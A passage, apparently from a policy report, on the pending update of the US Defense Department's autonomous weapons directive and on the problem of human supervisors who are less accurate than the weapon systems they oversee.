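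The directive's current version dates from January 2023. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending when Just Security published *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* in late July, and the 2023 text still seems to be the latest public version. Congress has also considered a bill that would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. The bill mentions human judgement without explaining what it would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

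The directive also doesn't address supervisors who are less accurate than the system they supervise. An operator can understand a weapon's limits in general and still be worse than the weapon at classifying the track on the screen. Regulators in both places could address this by asking for evidence, from cases with known answers, that supervisors correct more errors than they cause. The case of the fully trained Patriot crew in Kuwait shows that a training requirement can't replace such a test.
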